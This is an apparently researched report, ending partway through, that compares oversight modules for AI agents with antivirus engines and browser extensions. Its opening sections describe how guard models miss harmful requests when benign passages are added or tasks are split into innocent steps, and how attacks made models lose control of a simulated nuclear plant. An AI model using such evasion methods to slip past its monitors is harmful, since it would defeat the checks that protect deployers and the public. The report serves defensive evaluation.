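### Harmless documents that change a verdict

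Agents read many documents, and some hosts send all of that text to the oversight module. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how this text affects guard models. It compared five guards' verdicts on 6,795 harmful requests, with and without five harmless Wikipedia passages added to each request.

On average, the passages changed the verdict on 11% of requests, ranging from 3% to 24% depending on the guard. About 72% of the changes were from right to wrong, meaning the guard stopped recognising a harmful request. When the guards judged answers instead of requests, 8% of verdicts changed. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, 64% of those changes were for the worse.

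A single passage caused most of this effect, and adding more made little further difference. A buyer also could not rely on one ranking of the guards, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was the second most stable of the five on requests but the least stable on answers.

A company that tests a guard on short prompts may therefore overestimate how well it will work inside an agent. The same guard may also give different verdicts in different hosts, depending on how much of the conversation each host passes to it.

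Guards can also fail because harm is spread over several steps. *AgentHazard* (2026) split harmful tasks into steps that looked innocent one at a time. Given all the steps together, the best guard, from Meta's Llama Guard family, recognised 27% of the tasks. Three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard recognised between 15% and 17%, so larger versions did not help. Even if Llama Guard and the best Qwen3Guard recognised entirely different tasks, together they would catch only 44%.

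### When a mixed panel helps

Combining models that make similar mistakes can still be worthwhile. For a panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation r, a common estimate of how many independent votes it contains is

n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another and on similar tasks. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes. The panel barely beat its best member on one dataset and lost to it on two others. On the first dataset, the models were wrong 9% of the time even when all nine agreed.

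*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from labelling products for online shops. Its panel of 21 judges beat every individual judge, even though it was worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from a new family was worth more than adding another from a family already on the panel.

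These panels vote, whereas a typical stack of oversight modules blocks an action if any module flags it. Weak judges can outvote a good one only when decisions are made by vote, so Kohli's result casts more doubt on majority votes among modules than on stacking.

Mixing strong and weak models may help more than mixing strong ones. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and small open ones were barely correlated on the general dataset (average r = 0.07). Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the panel's independent votes there, from 1.9 to 3.8. On the safety dataset, the mixed panel was right 71% of the time, compared with 67% for the six leading models, but this difference of about 12 cases in 300 may be chance. Mo and colleagues mixed models in another way, by combining small specialist guards.

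The strongest evidence for diversity comes from *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which had four models take turns running the control room of a simulated nuclear power plant and replayed the same 149 attacks against each. Each model lost control of a critical safety function in 9% to 12% of attacks. Fifty attacks defeated at least one model, but none defeated all four. A plant that carried out an action only when all four models allowed it might therefore have survived every attack.

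Lee and colleagues call this an upper bound, because an attacker facing all four could adapt. They also describe the failures as almost disjoint, which overstates the result. With no overlap, 65 attacks would have defeated at least one model, and with independent failures about 55 would have. The actual number was 50, so the failures overlapped slightly more than chance would predict. The overlap is still much smaller than in most of the other studies, but each model faced each attack only once. The same model might fail on different attacks if run again, and that variation would make any two models look more different than they are. Running one model repeatedly would give the kind of baseline that Alotaibi and Ahmed used.

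The simulation also included ten optional guardrails, such as a rule that two operators must approve major actions. In one setup, turning on all ten cut the attack success rate on a small GPT model from 18% to 1%, but the rate on a small Claude model went from 33% to 43%. With 72 attacks in each condition, that increase could be chance, but the guardrails clearly didn't protect the Claude model nearly as well as the GPT model. A deployer that changes the model behind its agent should therefore retest its oversight modules, even if the modules are the same.

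## Antivirus engines run side by side

Antivirus software is the oldest large market in which many vendors sell interchangeable products that do the same protective job. An antivirus engine, the part of the product that examines files, works much like an oversight module. It receives a program and returns a verdict, and the computer then runs or blocks the program. Researchers have run dozens of engines on the same files, far more products than any of the guard-model tests described earlier included.

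### One active product per computer

Most home computers run one antivirus engine at a time. When someone installs another company's antivirus on Windows 10 or 11, it registers with Windows Security Center, and Windows normally turns off its built-in antivirus, Defender. Microsoft warns that two products providing active protection at once can conflict and slow the computer down. Home users can therefore switch among many vendors' products, but they remain exposed to threats that the active one misses.

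On company computers enrolled in Microsoft's paid security service, Defender goes into a passive mode instead. It keeps receiving updates but leaves the blocking to the other product. Microsoft still suggests setting each product to ignore the other, and notes that such exclusions can reduce protection. Trend Micro lists only one version of Defender that it has tested and officially supports in passive mode alongside its server product.

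If a third-party antivirus product expires or stops protecting the computer, Windows can turn Defender back on. When an oversight vendor fails, Anthropic's inference hooks and Copilot Studio can only allow the agent's action or block it. Agent hosts could instead include a simple backup module that takes over during an outage, which would be better than allowing the action unchecked and less disruptive than blocking it. The backup wouldn't help when a vendor's module keeps running but misses a lot, because, like Defender, it would take over only when the other product stops.

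### CloudAV, ten engines on every program

*CloudAV* (Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian, 2008) combined antivirus engines without the conflicts that arise when they share one computer. A small agent on each machine held every new program before it ran and sent it to a central service. Ten antivirus engines examined the file in parallel, each in its own virtual machine, and two further systems ran it in isolation to record what it did. Connecting an engine took 42 lines of code on average, so an administrator could easily replace one vendor's engine with another's.

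The researchers tested the ten antivirus engines on 7,220 pieces of malware collected over a year. The engines used signatures, the patterns by which they recognise known malware, from the day after collection ended. These are the average detection rates over every possible combination of a given size:

| Engines | Malware from the last three months | Malware from the last week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.9% | 59.6% |
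| 2 | 87.7% | 77.6% |
| 3 | 92.0% | 84.8% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 88.4% |
| 5 | 94.8% | 90.5% |
| 10 | 96.7% | 94.4% |

Adding a second engine raised detection of the newest malware by 18 percentage points. The sixth to tenth engines together added less than four points, so a buyer paying for each licence would probably stop at four or five engines.

The engines tended to miss the same samples. If their misses were independent, all ten would be expected to miss about one in 18,000 of the week-old samples, based on their individual miss rates. All ten actually missed about one in 18. The average correlation between two engines' misses is roughly 0.3, which is lower than Hossain and colleagues found among leading language models. A modest correlation has little effect on the prediction for a pair but makes it badly wrong for a large stack. The misses presumably overlap partly because some malware was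 too new for any vendor to have a signature for it.

Which engines a company combined mattered as much as how many. The best single engine, Kaspersky's, detected 78.6% of the week-old malware, while combinations of three detected between 69.1% and 93.6%. Price did not reliably predict detection, since four engines the researchers could use for free together detected 88.0%, more than any single engine in the test.

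### Pairs, triplets and the hardest sample

In *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines* (2009), Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues, a group centred on City University London, asked how many engines it takes to catch everything. They used 1,599 malicious programs that decoy computers had collected during 2008. They submitted each one daily for at least 30 days to VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many vendors' engines and reports each verdict.

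None of the 32 engines caught every sample every day, but 91 of the 496 possible pairs did. About a third of all pairs did better than the best single engine. Half of the pairs among the 14 strongest engines caught every sample every day. Pairing weak engines with each other helped little, and 14 of the 15 pairs among the six weakest still missed more than a tenth of the samples they received.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Diversity for Security*, extended the analysis to larger sets, leaving out the six weakest engines so as not to flatter the results. Cukier, Gashi and colleagues (2013), in *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?*, then repeated the work with 922 samples from August 2012 and the best 35 of 42 engines. In both studies, a set of engines caught a sample if any one of them flagged it:

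| | 2008 malware | 2012 malware |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that caught everything | 25% | under 12% |
| Triplets that caught everything | 52% | under 24% |
| Set size at which over half of sets caught everything | 3 | 6 |
| Set size at which 90% did | 6 | about 15 |
| Set size at which every set did | 15 | 32 |

Bishop and colleagues put the point of diminishing returns at about eight engines, where 99% of sets were perfect. That is higher than CloudAV's four or five because one miss on one day disqualified a set. The last row depends on the hardest sample. In 2012 one piece of malware got past 31 engines, so only a set of 32 was certain to catch it. A company can't know in advance how many engines it will need, because that depends on future attacks.

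Several features of these studies make the numbers less reliable than they look. Much malware rewrites itself each time it spreads, and Gashi and colleagues could sort 1,054 of their 1,599 samples into 81 families, so the engines faced far fewer distinct threats than files. VirusTotal also passes poorly detected samples to the vendors, so the daily submissions probably helped the engines improve during the test. All the files were malicious, so an engine that flagged everything would have ranked first.

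Engines also got worse. One stopped detecting 586 samples it had previously caught, at least for a time. Gashi and colleagues suggest that a vendor may delete a signature after it causes false alarms. An oversight module could lose detections in the same way, especially if the vendor's other customers have been complaining about blocked work, and a deployer that tests the module only once, when buying it, might not notice.

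### Sixty-five engines, fewer opinions

VirusTotal displays each engine's verdict separately, which makes the verdicts look like independent votes. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, tested whether they are independent by resubmitting 14,423 files daily for more than a year and recording the verdicts of 65 engines.

Sixteen of the engines fell into five groups whose members gave almost identical verdicts. The largest group contained six: Ad-Aware, BitDefender, Emsisoft, ESET-NOD32, GData and MicroWorld-eScan. On average, pairs in this group had nearly identical histories for 98% of the files, including the days on which their verdicts changed. Common ownership or licensing explains some of the other groups. ZoneAlarm, for example, runs Kaspersky's engine. Counting each group as one engine reduces the total from 65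 to 54. Under a looser definition of similarity, 28 engines merged into one group.

These figures measure all agreement, including on correct verdicts, so they aren't correlations between misses. But a company that added Emsisoft to BitDefender would have gained very little, and it couldn't have known this from the brand names.

Zhu and colleagues also counted how often one engine changed its verdict on a file within a week of another engine making the same change. AegisLab, Arcabit, Comodo and F-Secure followed other engines most often. The researchers point out that this isn't necessarily copying, because two vendors may use the same outside blacklist and one may react more slowly.

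When antivirus engines follow one another's verdicts, knowledge of new malware spreads quickly, which protects the customers of slower vendors. But mistakes spread too, and agreement between engines becomes less informative. If five engines flag a file, four may only be repeating the fifth's verdict. Zhu and colleagues recommend giving less weight to engines that belong to the same group.

The verdicts were also unstable. The engines changed them 2.6 million times, and about two-thirds of these changes came from an engine switching its verdict and then switching back a day later. Most changes came with an update to the engine, but in about 15% of cases the engine had the same version and update date on both days.

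### How many engines should have to object

If a computer blocks a file whenever any engine objects, it inherits every engine's false alarms. CloudAV therefore let the administrator choose how many engines had to agree. Oberheide and colleagues tried several thresholds on their malware and on 12 harmless files that at least one engine had wrongly flagged, including printer drivers and a password recovery tool:

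| Engines that must object | Malware missed | Harmless files blocked, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 12 |
| 2 | 3.7% | 5 |
| 3 | 4.8% | 2 |
| 4 | 6.1% | 0 |

Removing all the false alarms lowers detection by less than four percentage points, as Oberheide and colleagues report, but that nearly triples the share of malware that gets through, from 2.3% to 6.1%. Twelve files are also too few to estimate how often ordinary users would encounter a false alarm.

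With dozens of engines, the case for requiring more than one objection is much stronger. Zhu and colleagues found 93 research papers that described how they turned VirusTotal's results into a single label, and 50 of them labeled a file malicious if even one engine flagged it. Under that rule, 42% of the files in the year-long experiment counted as malicious on some days and harmless on others. Requiring two engines reduced the figure to 3%.

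A stable label can still be wrong, so Zhu and colleagues also built files they knew to be malicious or harmless. They made 120 versions of known ransomware and 80 versions of two harmless programs, then scrambled the code of all 200 with tools that legitimate companies use to protect their software from copying. They also compiled 156 harmless programs without scrambling them.

A threshold of between 2 and 15 engines worked well on the ordinary programs, but no threshold worked well on the scrambled ones. About three-quarters of the engines flagged at least one harmless scrambled file, and a quarter flagged more than 70% of them, probably because they treated scrambling as a sign of malware. The threshold had to be about 45 to 55 engines for 95% of the files the system flagged to be malicious, and at that level it caught only half of the ransomware. Restricting the vote to nine engines with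 a good reputation hardly helped, since several of them, including Microsoft's and Symantec's, also flagged harmless scrambled files.

The harmless scrambled files all came from two programs, so the exact rates may not apply more widely, but the same failure could easily affect oversight modules. Voting removes false alarms only when the modules make different ones. If most guard models treat any mention of passwords as suspicious, requiring three of them to agree won't prevent false alarms about an agent that helps staff reset passwords. A deployer using a voting rule therefore wants the modules' false alarms to differ, which reverses the earlier advice to want them to coincide in a stack where any module can block.

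Majority voting also did better on the 2012 malware than on the 2008 malware. Cukier and colleagues found that more than 34% of sets of 27 or 29 engines caught every 2012 sample when a majority of the set had to flag it. In the 2008 data, that share never exceeded 6% for any set size. Few companies would license 27 engines, though, and the study included no harmless files, so it could not measure whether majority voting reduced false alarms.

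### Laboratories and the versions they test

Laboratories such as AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and SE Labs regularly run rival antivirus products against the same malware and count false alarms as well as misses. A vendor therefore can't score well just by flagging everything, and a product that flags too little risks a bad public score. Buyers of oversight modules mostly lack this kind of comparison.

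Fair comparisons are hard to design even for antivirus products. A modern product combines signatures with checks on what a program does when it runs, so a test that only scans files may leave out much of the protection. Gashi and colleagues name this as one of the problems that AMTSO, the testing standards body, was created to address.

The tested version also has to be the one that customers use. Zhu and colleagues compared 36 vendors' desktop products with the same vendors' engines on VirusTotal and found that every pair disagreed on some files. On average, the two versions gave different verdicts on more than a quarter of the ransomware files. The VirusTotal versions generally caught more malware, while the desktop versions raised fewer false alarms. The main comparison ran the desktop products offline, and reconnecting them to the internet narrowed the gap but did not close it. A customer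 who chose a product by its VirusTotal record would often have got one that flagged fewer files.

Vendors sometimes deliberately submit a different version for testing than the one most customers use. In 2015 AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin withdrew that year's certifications from the Chinese company Qihoo 360. It had submitted products with Bitdefender's engine switched on, but the engine was off by default in the versions most of its users received. An oversight vendor could do something similar by sending a laboratory a large, slow guard model and selling customers a small, fast one under the same name. Laboratories can guard against this by obtaining the product as an ordinary customer would.

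Public testing hasn't removed poor products from the market either. Laboratories were already publishing comparisons in 2007, when the ten engines in the CloudAV study detected between 40% and 79% of week-old malware. The full products may have caught some of the rest by monitoring its behaviour. Still, the gap between the engines suggests that tests allow customers to choose a good product but don't ensure that they will.

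### What carries over to agents

A malicious file is usually malicious on every computer, so VirusTotal can send a missed sample to every antivirus vendor, and each can study it without knowing whose machine it came from. An agent's harmful action is often harmful only in context. The same email containing a customer's order history is fine if it goes to her but a leak if it goes to an attacker. To learn from a miss, a vendor would need to know who asked for the email, what the agent had read and whose address the email went to. Few companies would want to share a record so full of private data with competing vendors.

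CloudAV had a milder form of this problem. Its servers couldn't observe everything an engine on the user's computer could, such as which other programs were running. Oberheide and colleagues suggested sending some of that information along with the file, but acknowledged that the complete state of a computer could be too large to send. They also expected that some users, such as law firms, might refuse to send their files to a central service.

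Some material from attacks on agents is easier to share. Planted instructions, malicious tool descriptions and infected software packages are text or files that attackers may use against many companies, so vendors could pool them much as they pool malware. Attackers could respond by having a language model reword the planted instruction for each target, similar to malware that rewrites itself.

The practice of rechecking old decisions carries over in part to AI agents. CloudAV kept the files it had examined, so when a vendor released new signatures, the service could scan them again and list every computer that had run a newly recognised threat. Rescanning matters because detection often comes late. Among the samples that McAfee's engine eventually detected, the average delay was 48 days. A deployer could likewise store what its agent read and did, and run a later module over those records.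 If the module found an unnoticed leak, the deployer could change passwords or warn customers, though it couldn't recall an email that had already been sent. The deployer would also have to protect the sensitive data in the archive.

Running several modules side by side is also less economical for agents than for antivirus. In one university computer lab, users launched programs about 20,500 times a day but used only 217 different ones. CloudAV could reuse an earlier verdict more than 99% of the time, so apart from the licences, ten engines cost little more in daily use than one. A deployer can't safely reuse a verdict on an agent's email, because the same message may be harmless in one conversation and a leak in the next. Every module has to check every action afresh, and each check costs money and adds delay.

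## Browser extensions as third-party protection

A browser extension is a small program, usually by an outside developer, that adds features to a web browser. Some extensions protect the user. Ad blockers and privacy tools stop pages from loading advertisements and trackers, which are scripts that record what people do online. Data-loss-prevention extensions stop employees from copying company data to places where it shouldn't go. All of these are oversight modules hosted by the browser.

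Browser extensions resemble agent modules more closely than antivirus engines do in one respect, because the browser's maker decides what an extension can inspect, how it reaches users and which extension prevails when two disagree. Google makes those decisions for Chrome, the most popular browser, and earns money from ads that ad-blocking extensions remove.

### Permissions, store review and updates

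Every extension includes a manifest, a file that lists the permissions it needs. Some permissions cover browser functions such as downloads, and others specify the websites where the extension may act. Protective extensions tend to need broad permissions. For example, a data-loss-prevention extension can't detect an employee pasting customer records into an unfamiliar website unless it can read that website.

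Google reviews extensions before publishing them in the Chrome Web Store, and it examines more closely those that ask for access to every website. Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, found that malicious extensions often listed many separate Google addresses instead, possibly to avoid the closer review. A quarter of them listed at least 198 addresses.

Chrome normally updates installed extensions without asking the user. This delivers security fixes quickly, but it also means that a company may end up running different code from what it approved.

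### What gets through review

Hsu and colleagues used a daily archive of the store to count extensions with known security problems between July 2020 and May 2023. They found 10,426 that contained malware, 15,404 that broke the store's policies and 184 with exploitable flaws, together about a tenth of the extensions in their data. The last figure is probably far too low, because all 184 came from one earlier study that looked for one kind of flaw.

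The malicious extensions had 280 million users in total, the policy-breaking ones 63 million and the vulnerable ones 3 million. A person who installed several of these extensions is counted more than once, so the number of people affected is smaller.

Malware stayed in the store for an average of 380 days after its last update. Google's own earlier study, *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues), reported that Google removed half of all malware within 25 minutes of its creation. The two figures could both be right, because an archive that samples the store once a day will miss most extensions that last only minutes. The 380-day average therefore describes malware that had already got past the first checks.

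User ratings did little to help identify malicious extensions. Among extensions with ratings, the median score was 5 out of 5 for harmless extensions and 4.997 for malicious ones. People can easily tell whether an extension does what it advertises, but not whether it also copies their data.

Google also missed some violations that should have been easy to catch. Hsu and colleagues found nine screenshot tools with identical background code. Google removed three of them for policy violations, but on three separate dates over two months, although none had changed in the meantime. *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) found that 86% of rule-breaking extensions closely resembled ones that Google had already vetted.

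More recent work suggests the problem continues. The store now has about 200,000 extensions with almost two billion active users (Fass, 2026). Olsson (2026) looked for extensions that were repeatedly updated at the same times and found a campaign of 146 extensions that spread malicious advertising. Chrome and Microsoft's Edge can run the same extensions but have separate stores, so a malicious extension that one store removes can remain in the other. *Two Heads are Better Than One* (Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass, 2026) compared the two stores and found 11 malicious extensions with almost 134,000 users.

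These counts cover extensions of every kind, including protective ones. *Introducing PCVARK and their malicious ad blockers* (2023) describes two malicious ad blockers with 700,000 users each. Its author picked the first more or less at random.

### Cyberhaven's malicious update

Cyberhaven sells data-loss prevention to companies. Its Chrome extension can detect an employee copying files from an important database to an insecure tool, and can block the transfer or ask for an explanation. In December 2024 an attacker replaced it with a version that stole data. Cyberhaven (2024) and its chief executive, Ting (2024), in *Cyberhaven’s Chrome extension security incident and what we’re doing about it*, give this sequence, with times in UTC:

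1. On 24 December an employee opened a phishing email, which led to a genuine Google page for granting access to outside applications. He approved one called "Privacy Policy Extension".
2. The approval let the attacker publish in the Chrome Web Store under Cyberhaven's name. The attacker never needed the employee's password, and Google did not ask him for a second login factor, although he had that protection turned on.
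3. The attacker copied the real extension, added malicious code and submitted it as version 24.10.4. It passed Google's review.
4. The malicious code was active from 1:32 on 25 December. Browsers that updated automatically received it, and it began collecting login cookies and details of advertising accounts from people who visited Facebook.
5. Cyberhaven detected the attack at 23:54 that evening and removed the malicious version within an hour. The code stayed active until 2:50 on 26 December.
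6. Cyberhaven published a clean version, 24.10.5, which reached browsers by the same automatic updates. It notified affected customers at 10:09.

Based on these times, the malicious code was active for just over 25 hours. The Record's *Cyber startup employee hacked to distribute malicious Chrome extension* reports more than 30 hours.

The extension's store listing showed more than 400,000 users, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hackers compromise Chrome extensions with 400,000+ users* (2024). Cyberhaven did not disclose how many received the malicious version. The same campaign may have compromised over 30 other extensions, with more than 2.6 million users between them, according to Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025).

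A company that chose Cyberhaven after carefully comparing data-loss-prevention vendors would have had no protection against this, because the update channel replaced the sound product it had tested with a different one under the same name.

RH-ISAC's *Cyberhaven Extension Compromise Part of Broader Campaign Affecting Multiple Chrome Extensions* advises companies to pin extensions, which means staying on an approved version until someone approves the next. Pinning would have stopped this attack, but a pinned extension also misses urgent fixes. A middle option is to update a few browsers first. If a company with 10,000 browsers had updated 5% of them and waited two days before updating the rest, at most 500 would have received the malicious version. The customer has to control the delay, because an attacker who has taken over the vendor's account could switch off a delay set there.

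Cyberhaven planned to give customers this control, host the extension itself, and have its software on each computer check that nobody had altered the extension. The company complained that Google's store offered few security controls and didn't let it sign the extension, which would have let browsers reject a version that Cyberhaven hadn't approved.

Pinning is harder for many agent modules. A module connected to Anthropic's inference hooks runs on a server that the customer often doesn't control, so the vendor, or someone who has broken into the vendor's systems, can change it at any time without sending the customer an update. But the server can only read what the host sends it and answer "allow" or "deny", so it can't collect cookies from an employee's browser.

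### Extensions that change hands

An attacker can also get control of an extension by buying it. Nano Adblocker and Nano Defender were blocking tools with probably about 300,000 downloads, according to BornCity (2020). Their developer, Hugo Xu, no longer had time to maintain them, and in October 2020 he announced that he had sold the project to two Turkish developers. The new owners soon changed the software to collect personal information. PortSwigger's *Popular software changed to collect user info by new owners* reports that Raymond Hill, who develops the rival blocker uBlock Origin, examined the new version and told people to uninstall it. Having several vendors helped here because one of them had the skill and motive to inspect another's product.

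A more recent sale involved QuickLens, an image-search extension with 7,000 users. Cyberwarzone's *Chrome extensions turned malicious after ownership transfer* reports that the developer listed QuickLens for sale on 11 October 2025 and that it changed owners on 1 February 2026. Sixteen days later, on 17 February, the new owner released an update that removed security instructions that websites send to the browser. The update kept all the old features, so users would have had little reason to notice. According to The Hacker News (2026), the original developer's extensions had all received the store's "Featured" badge. The buyer acquired the badge along with the users, although it reflected Google's opinion of the extension before the sale.

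An extension can also start harming its users without being sold. On 9 July 2025 an update to Urban VPN Proxy, a privacy extension, began copying users' conversations with AI chatbots. Researchers at Koi discovered this and found the same code in seven other extensions from the publisher, including ad blockers and security tools. The eight had more than 8 million users, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Urban VPN Proxy Accused of Harvesting AI Chat Conversations*. Urban VPN Proxy also had an "AI protection" feature that warned people against sharing sensitive data with chatbots. Koi found that the extension copied the conversations whether or not this feature was on, and that the publisher sold them to advertisers.

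Oversight vendors for agents change hands often, as the acquisitions of 2025 and 2026 show. Most buyers are established security companies, which makes theft unlikely, but a new owner can still change what the module blocks or where it sends data. A host could reduce the risk by telling customers when the owner changes and holding back updates until they agree to continue.

### When two extensions disagree

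Suppose a user has two extensions, and one wants to block a request that the other wants to allow. Chrome has a fixed procedure for this, set out in Google's *browser.declarativeNetRequest*:

1. Chrome collects each extension's rules that match the request.
2. Within each extension it picks the rule to which the developer gave the highest priority. If there is a tie, "allow" beats "block", and "block" beats "redirect".
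3. Chrome then compares the extensions' choices. Here "block" beats "redirect", and "redirect" beats "allow".
4. If two extensions make the same kind of choice, Chrome follows the one that the user installed more recently.

| Older extension | Newer extension | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Allow | Chrome blocks the request |
| Redirect to a harmless substitute | Block | Chrome blocks the request |
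| Redirect to page A | Redirect to page B | Chrome loads page B |
| Redirect to page A | Allow | Chrome loads page A |

An extension can make exceptions to its own rules but not to another extension's. This is like stacking two oversight modules and blocking an action if either one flags it, so a user with two blockers gets the mistaken blocks from both.

The rule for redirects is less sensible. A privacy extension might redirect a shopping link to a version without tracking codes, while a newer coupon extension redirects it to a version that earns the coupon company a commission. The browser follows the coupon extension because it was installed more recently, regardless of which one the user trusts more. Installation order also matters for headers, the instructions that accompany a request or a web page. If a newer extension removes a header, an older security extension can't put it back.

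Some extension rules depend on the server's response, so Chrome can apply them only after it has sent the request. Blocking the response at that point keeps it from the page, but the server has already received whatever the page sent. Similarly, checking an AI agent's tool call after it runs is too late to stop an email from being sent.

Hosts also differ on whether modules may interfere with each other. In Chrome, one extension can block requests that another extension makes. A security extension could use this to stop a malicious one from sending out stolen data, but a malicious one could also stop a blocker from downloading new rules. Firefox copied the feature, but Wu, in *[DNR] Prevent DNR from affecting requests from other extensions by default*, proposed turning it off by default. A vendor that sells the same extension for both browsers can't assume it will have the same powers in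 each.

### Manifest V3 and the end of live blocking

In 2018 Google announced Manifest V3, a new set of rules for what extensions can do. Its most controversial change was to how extensions block requests.

Under Manifest V2, Chrome paused each request and passed it to the ad blocker, whose code decided what to do with it. Under Manifest V3, the blocker gives Chrome a list of rules in advance, such as "block scripts from this address", and Chrome checks each request against the list without running the blocker's code. Manifest V3 also shuts down an extension's background program when it is idle, and forbids extensions from downloading code that wasn't in the package Google reviewed.

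Google gave privacy, security and speed as its reasons. An extension that only supplies rules can block a request without reading it, so a malicious one has less to steal. This argument is sound but limited, because many extensions can still read web pages by inserting scripts into them. Cyberhaven's attacker used such a script to collect Facebook data. The speed argument is weaker, because Borgolte and Feamster found in 2020 that ad blockers under the old system didn't noticeably slow the browser.

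The makers of ad blockers objected that fixed rules can't adapt to new or unexpected trackers as live code can. They also worried about limits on the number of rules. Google guarantees each extension at least 30,000 of the rules that ship with it, and any more come from a pool shared by all of the user's extensions, so a second blocker might leave the first with fewer rules. Critics pointed out that a company with a large advertising business was restricting the software that removes ads. Google raised some of the limits after talking to the blockers' makers.

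*Privacy vs. Profit* (2025) tested whether blocking had become worse. It compared the old and new versions of Adblock Plus, AdGuard, Stands and uBlock Origin on 114 websites that carry ads, visiting each site ten times and using a browser with no blocker as the baseline. On average, the new versions blocked 0.04 fewer ads and 1.6 more trackers per site, but neither difference was statistically significant. The new version of Stands blocked about 26 trackers, compared with about 20 for the old one.

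The blockers' makers had evidently adapted well, at least for ordinary websites. But the researchers tested only home pages and default settings, and they left out sites that try to defeat ad blockers, where the ability to react to something unexpected probably matters most. The results therefore don't rule out a loss of effectiveness on those sites, and an attacker trying to get past an agent's oversight module is more like them than like an ordinary news page.

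Agent hosts face a similar choice between running a vendor's code and applying rules the vendor declares. If the host applied the rules itself, the vendor wouldn't need to receive customers' conversations or respond within a time limit. Such rules could forbid email to outside addresses, but they couldn't determine whether a particular customer should receive a particular file.

### Four blockers and the trackers nobody sees

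The same experiment also ran the new versions of all four blockers together. The browser then blocked a median of about 33 trackers per site, compared with 20.5 for Adblock Plus alone and about 26 for AdGuard or Stands. Most of this improvement came from uBlock Origin Lite, the new version of uBlock Origin, which blocked about as many by itself (a median of around 34). Like the seven safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, the combination depended largely on its best member. Sharing the pool of rules did no visible harm.

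The results also give some evidence about how well users choose. All four products blocked a similar number of ads, with medians between about 2.1 and 2.6 per site. The number of trackers they blocked varied much more, from about 17 per site for Adblock Plus to 34 for uBlock Origin. Yet in August 2024 the older version of Adblock Plus had more than 45 million Chrome users, while the older version of uBlock Origin had 34 million.

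Both are free, so price can't explain this. A more likely reason is that people notice ads but not trackers, so the products have to compete on blocking ads but can differ widely on blocking trackers without losing many users. Some people may only want to block ads, and Adblock Plus can block more trackers if the user changes its settings. Still, the pattern roughly fits the weakest-choice prediction for buyers who can't observe what a module misses. It is a mild case, since the strongest blocker was also very popular.

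### Paying to get past the filter

Since 2011, Adblock Plus's Acceptable Ads programme has let through ads that meet its criteria for not disrupting the page. The setting is on by default, and users can turn it off. AdBlock, another popular blocker, also takes part, according to its *Acceptable Ads FAQ*.

Adblock Plus charges companies for letting their ads through if they gain more than 10 million extra ad views a month from the programme. The Next Web (2015) reported that the fee was 30% of the additional revenue. Fortune (2016) named Google and Amazon among the companies that paid. Google was therefore paying a module's maker to let its ads through while controlling a browser the module ran in.

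*Measuring the impact and perception of acceptable advertisements* found that the list of exceptions grew from 9 filters in 2011 to over 5,900 in spring 2015, when at least one applied on 59% of the 5,000 most popular websites. The exceptions also covered ads on 2.6 million parked domains, which are web addresses that hold little except advertising.

Adblock Plus defends the programme by saying that there is no "pay-to-play", because every ad has to meet the same criteria whether or not the company pays, and anyone can inspect the list and challenge an entry. Most participants pay nothing. Read the Docs, a software documentation site, confirms in *Update on Ad Blocking and Acceptable Ads* that it joined for free and didn't have to change its ads. More than half of its visitors with ad blockers allowed acceptable ads, but the setting is on by default, so it's hard to know how many of them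 chose it.

Palant, the founder of Adblock Plus, said in MIT Technology Review's *The ad blocking kingpin reshaping the web as he prefers it* (2015) that journalism and blogs need advertising to survive, and that the fees pay for the people who judge the ads. He argued that if everyone blocked all ads, publishers would lose their income or put their effort into defeating the blockers. Letting modest ads through gives publishers a reason to make their ads less annoying.

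This is a reasonable defence of exceptions, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. If a large publisher would gain $1 million from an exception, Adblock Plus earns $300,000 by granting it and nothing by refusing. The company can apply its criteria honestly to every ad and still have a strong reason to keep those criteria loose.

An oversight vendor could run a similar scheme for agents by charging software companies to have their tools on a list of trusted ones. It could truthfully say that every tool on the list met its standards and that customers could turn the list off. Mistakes would do more harm, since an unwanted ad is a nuisance but a badly secured tool could leak a customer database. A deployer would at least need to know that the list existed, who had paid to be on it and whether it was on by default.

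Under Chrome's rules for conflicts between extensions, an exception in Adblock Plus doesn't override another extension's block. If a user has installed both Adblock Plus and uBlock Origin Lite, the latter can still block ads from a company that has paid Adblock Plus.

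## When a security tool is itself the cause of harm

A security product can do damage that would not have happened without it, whereas an ad blocker that lets some ads through for payment leaves its users no worse off than if they had no blocker. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In March 2026 attackers took over Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws, and used it to reach LiteLLM. LiteLLM is a gateway through which many AI agents call language models, and many guardrail products connect to it.

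### How a pattern file crashed Windows

CrowdStrike's Falcon product runs a program called a sensor on each computer to look for signs of an attack. Part of the sensor is a driver in the kernel, the core of the operating system. From there it can monitor and block every program that starts and every file that changes. But a failure in kernel code usually stops the whole computer, whereas an ordinary program that fails stops only itself.

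CrowdStrike updates the sensor in two ways. New versions contain new code, which goes through Microsoft's certification tests. Between versions, the company sends out files of patterns that tell the existing code what to look for. One of these pattern files caused the crash, as CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains:

1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a sensor that could detect attacks on the channels Windows programs use to communicate. The definition for these patterns listed 21 values to compare, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
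2. Tests didn't expose the mismatch, because every test pattern accepted anything as the 21st value, so the sensor never had to look it up. The first patterns sent to customers did the same and worked normally.
3. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two new patterns, one of which required a specific 21st value.
4. The program that checks pattern files before release assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values, and approved the file.
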